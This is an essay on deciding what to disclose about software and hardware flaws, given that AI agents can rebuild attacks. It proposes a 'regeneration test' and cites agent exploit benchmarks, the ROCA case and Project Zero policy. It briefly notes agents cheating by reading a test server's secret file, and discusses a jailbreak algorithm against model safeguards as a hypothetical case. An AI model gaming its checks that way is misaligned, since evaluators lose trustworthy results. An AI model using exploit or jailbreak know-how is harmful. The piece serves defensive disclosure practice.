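Agents find it harder to produce a working exploit than to trigger a flaw. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the compiled versions of open-source programs from before and after a patch, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, triggered 88 of the 100 real flaws but broke into a test server in only 20 cases. Publishing an input that merely crashes a program therefore gives such an agent little that it couldn't produce itself, while publishing a complete exploit gives it something it usually failed to produce.

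Attackers use published code. In an SC Media article, Douglas McKee describes how they used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organizations within hours in December 2025. McKee still favours publication because it helps defenders write detection rules faster, but those organizations had no time to benefit from such rules.

A severity rating, by contrast, probably helps defenders more than attackers. In four of the successful attacks in CyberBinGym, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak and searched the old program for a better one. An agent that can judge severity itself gains little from a published rating, but an administrator with hundreds of updates to install needs one to decide which to install first.

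### A regeneration test

Before publishing anything, a finder can test how much each part would help an attacker. They start by giving a capable agent only what is already public and asking it to produce the attack, or another that works as well. They run this several times and record the time, cost and number of successes. They then repeat the runs, adding first the planned announcement, then the severity, then the class of weakness, and so on. The rise in success at each step measures how much the added part would help an attacker.

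Suppose the agent succeeds in 1 of 20 runs with public material, 2 of 20 when also told that the flaw exists, and 15 of 20 when given the class of weakness. The finder can safely announce that the flaw exists, but should withhold the class until a fix is ready.

The record has to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* asks people who report flaws found by AI to include the prompt, the model, the version of the code, the agent's tools and the number of runs. The same list would work for this record.

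Nobody seems to run such a test before deciding what to disclose. The closest example is a set of comparisons by Wijayadi and colleagues, who changed one condition at a time for Codex. They used old flaws, so no disclosure decision depended on the results. The comparison of descriptions covers 50 flaws, and the others cover 20.

| What changed | Flaw triggered | Flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the patched program | 55% → 90% | 10% → 25% |
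| Adding a description of the flaw | 90% → 86% | 24% → 20% |
| Raising the model's reasoning from none to the maximum | 30% → 90% | 0% → 25% |
| Allowing three attempts instead of one | 68% → 90% | 12% → 25% |

The patched program cut the cost of each successful exploit from about $366 to $126. But this drop is based on five successes instead of two, a difference that could be chance. The increase in flaws triggered, from 11 to 18, is better evidence that the patch helped.

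The description made no clear difference to Codex's success, although it made success 13 times as likely in Richard Fang's 2024 experiment. This may be partly because models have improved since then, but Codex also had a patch to study, and Fang's agent did not. How much a part helps an attacker depends on what else is public, so the finder should test the parts by adding them in the order in which they would be released.

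### What a failure means

If an agent fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. An attacker with that success rate would need about four runs on average to succeed. Lowering the limit to 5% takes around 60 straight failures, which would cost about $1,900 at the $31 a run that Codex cost with the patched program.

Sixty failures would prove little if the finder tested the wrong agent. Codex, for example, exploited nothing when its reasoning was switched off. On the full set of 100 flaws, Claude Opus 5 exploited six and the open-weight Kimi K3 exploited none. A finder who tested only Kimi K3 would have concluded that all 100 were safe from agents.

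Running an agent again may be a better use of money than letting it run for longer. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to crash the unpatched version. With one run per flaw, it succeeded on 56, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw. Each run could last up to ten hours, but every success came within 34 minutes, and the agent gave up on the rest within about 71 minutes. Further runs raised the total to 64.

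A refusal doesn't count as a failure, because an attacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' safeguards disabled, under the developers' programmes for trusted users. Independent researchers may not be able to get that access.

Even a well-run test goes out of date. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best restricted ones by roughly four to seven months in tests of hacking ability. If a restricted model can regenerate the attack and the open ones can't, the finder can expect that anyone will be able to within about that time. If every model fails, the finder can't reliably predict when one will succeed, so they should repeat the test whenever a much stronger model comes out. A restriction justified by a failed test should expire no later than the next test.

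Successes can also mislead. The agent may cheat, for example by reading the test server's secret file directly, so Wijayadi and colleagues checked each apparent success by hand. The person writing the instructions knows the answer and may give some of it away. The agent has also been told that there is something to find, unlike an attacker choosing among thousands of programs.

Finally, the test can leak the finding. The prompts pass through the model developer's servers, and an agent with open internet access could post its results or attack a real system. CyberBinGym's agents could reach only the model and a few software repositories. Running an open-weight model on the finder's own machine avoids sending anything out, but tests a weaker attacker. Each successful test also creates another copy of the attack that somebody could steal.

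### When the announcement gives it away

In October 2017 researchers announced that chips made by Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys. They held back the attack until a conference, to give people time to replace their keys. Owners first had to find out whether their keys were weak, so the researchers released open-source checking tools with the announcement (CRoCS's *Public disclosure*).

*Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) describes how two cryptographers tested how much of the attack they could work out from what had already been released. They had the main ideas within a day. Within a week, working part-time, they had an attack that ran faster than the original. The source code of a checking tool showed what pattern the weak keys had in common. The pattern suggested how the chip had made the keys, and they completed the attack using methods already in the literature.

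They did this without AI agents, but they were experts, and the finders helped by confirming a guess they had emailed about how the chip worked. Anyone who withholds an attack should be careful about answering such emails, since confirming a correct guess can save an attacker days of work on wrong ideas.

The finders may not have been able to release much less. Estonia alone had 750,000 identity cards at risk. A website that checked people's keys would have hidden the code, but an attacker could have worked out the pattern by submitting many numbers. Some of the same researchers had also already published the pattern in 2016. A regeneration test could have given an AI agent the 2016 paper first and then added the tool. If the attack became easy only with the tool, the finders would have had a reason to give the tool privately to the largest users first.

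CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) warned that attackers could also use the detection tool to find out which keys were worth attacking. A detection rule can therefore be as sensitive as a description of the flaw.

Someone who only wants credit for a discovery can announce much less. Bernstein and Lange posted *hashes* of their notes as they worked. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets people check later that the document existed on a certain date, but doesn't reveal its contents. A hash alone gives attackers almost no help, but it doesn't warn defenders either. Google's zero-knowledge proof did warn them, but a researcher published a comparable attack two months later.

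### Early notice without details

Project Zero's early notices, which name the product but not the flaw, began as a trial in July 2025. The team was still updating them in early November 2026, but Silvanovich announced the shorter deadlines later that month without saying whether the notices would continue. Willis explained that a chip maker, for example, may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on. The phone makers can learn from an early notice that a fix is coming.

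On 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 flaws that were still within their deadline. A typical entry gives Apple as the vendor and "Image Codecs" as the product. That reveals very little about any one flaw, but 30 of the 44 entries concern Apple's image-handling software, so an attacker can see from the list which code to point an agent at.

Notices reveal more about small projects. In a Hacker News discussion of the trial, the commenter woodruffw noted that a stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes. Someone who knows a fix is coming can examine all of them, and an agent could do so within minutes of each change. Saying nothing until the release would be safer for such projects.

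It is hard to tell whether the notices get fixes to users sooner. The page has a column for the date the first user's device was protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws.

### Trusted recipients and human approval

Sensitive details can also go to a few approved people. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general lessons widely and giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk before there is a remedy, since companies may otherwise keep quiet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out similar options for how much to disclose about outside reviews of AI developers, from nothing, to only the fact that a review took place, to a summary of the findings. It assumes the developer's relevant staff see everything first.

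By default, Google Project Zero refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen arrangements with trusted recipients lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about whom to include.

Researchers can sometimes make data useful to developers without releasing it. A researcher with 500 working jailbreaks, for example, could let approved developers submit a filter and tell them what share of the jailbreaks it blocks, instead of sending the jailbreaks to every developer that asks. The developers would learn less than they would from the prompts, but they would have no prompts to leak. The researcher would have to limit the number of submissions, or someone could use the scores to work out what the prompts contain.

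Someone also has to approve each release. OpenAI and Anthropic already have people review flaws their models find, according to Syed and Khan, who propose a stricter system. In their design, an approval covers one exact text, one set of recipients and a limited time, and any change to these or to the evidence cancels it. An AI model may draft the text but can't approve it. In a test on invented cases, their software accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Without the check on recipients, it accepted 25 invalid requests.

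This shows that the software follows its rules, but not that it would prevent real leaks. An approved recipient can still pass the text on. The safeguard is most useful against mistakes, such as sending the full report to people who should have received only the warning.

### Three cases

The following cases use invented test results. The table gives the decisions they lead to.

| Part | Server flaw with a patch ready | Attack algorithm made from published parts | Hardware flaw that will last for years |
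|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and severity | Everyone, with the patch | Everyone, at once | Maker and large users, then everyone once a workaround exists |
| Class of weakness | Everyone, with the patch | Developers, then everyone after 30 days | Maker and large users, with a review at each new test |
| Working code | Everyone, with the patch | Developers, then everyone after 30 days | Maker only, with a review at each new test |
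| Target-specific inputs | Each server's owner | Each model's developer | Each device's owner |
| Fix or detection rule | Everyone, at once | Everyone, as soon as one works | Large users, then everyone if it doesn't reveal the attack |

The agent finds the document server's missing ownership check in 9 of 20 runs when it has only the old program, and in all 20 when it also has the patch. Anyone who reads the line the patch adds can write the exploit, so withholding the exploit code would protect nobody, and administrators can use it to check that the patch works. But if a flaw were hard to exploit, for example if the agent could crash the program in 18 of 20 runs but never take control of it, the finder should hold the exploit back for perhaps 30 days while users install the patch.

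In the algorithm case, a researcher has combined two published methods into a stronger attack on AI models' safeguards. When the agent is given every relevant paper that was public before the discovery, it designs an equally strong attack in 7 of 20 runs, so keeping the algorithm secret would not delay attackers for long. There is also no single patch to wait for, and developers need the algorithm to test their defences. Sharing it with them a month before publication lets them start testing, and publication then lets everyone else who builds defences use it too.

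If the agent had failed all 20 times but succeeded 12 times when told which two papers to combine, the choice of papers would be the detail to keep secret. Even the title of a talk could reveal it. The researcher should then publish only how well the attack works, give developers the method privately, and repeat the test whenever a much stronger model comes out.

The hardware flaw is in a chip inside electricity meters, and power companies replace these meters every ten years. The agent fails in all 60 runs with public material and succeeds once in 60 when told that a flaw exists. With a tool that detects vulnerable meters, it succeeds 25 times. The finder should tell the chip maker and the power companies privately, so that they can block remote commands to the meters or watch for unusual ones. Households could not act on a public warning before then. The tool should stay with the power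 companies, since releasing it would come close to releasing the attack.

This secret is unlikely to last as long as the meters. Even if other people found only half of the remaining flaws of this kind each year, they would find 97% within five years. Secrecy gives the companies time to develop a workaround, which they should start on immediately. When an agent begins to reproduce the attack from public material alone, the finder should publish whatever the owners still need, because attackers can probably get the withheld details anyway.

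Real hardware embargoes have been far shorter than ten years. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest period was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Estonia began blocking its weak keys 18 days after the 2017 announcement. Owners can often stop relying on the faulty part of a device long before they can replace the device.

### Objections

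This procedure would bring back the case-by-case decisions that Project Zero has just dropped for lack of time. Testing five sets of information 20 times each takes 100 runs, which would cost about $400 at the price Pu and colleagues paid and about $3,100 at Codex's. A large company can afford this, but someone also has to check the successes and make the decisions. For most software flaws, a fixed deadline is therefore better. The full test makes sense only when the result could change the decision and a mistake would have lasting effects, as with general attack methods and hardware.

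The people who run the test also have an interest in the result. A researcher who wants to give a conference talk can use a strong model and plenty of hints to show that secrecy is pointless, while a vendor that wants silence can use a weak model and stop after five failures. Before the test starts, both sides could agree on the model, the number of runs and the success rate that would justify publication. An outsider could then repeat a sample of the runs.

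*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a review committee for dangerous information. The committee would record each decision on a standard form with a date for reconsidering it, which would make it harder to extend a restriction indefinitely without giving a reason. But outside checking is not yet a habit in AI research. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample was tiny and only one person assessed it.

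Another finder could also make withholding details pointless by publishing everything the next day. Google found this to be a real risk, but the other finder may not publish. A contributor to the Openwall thread pointed out that a second finder might be an honest researcher who sends in a duplicate report, or an attacker who uses the flaw while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. Bernstein and Lange sent their attack to the original finders and at first posted only hashes and a claim about the attack's speed.

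The release plan should say what happens if the flaw becomes public early. The finder can prepare the warning, the workaround and the detection rule on the day of the private report, and publish them as soon as someone else reveals the flaw. If the finder writes them only after the leak, defenders have to wait while attackers' agents are already working on attacks.
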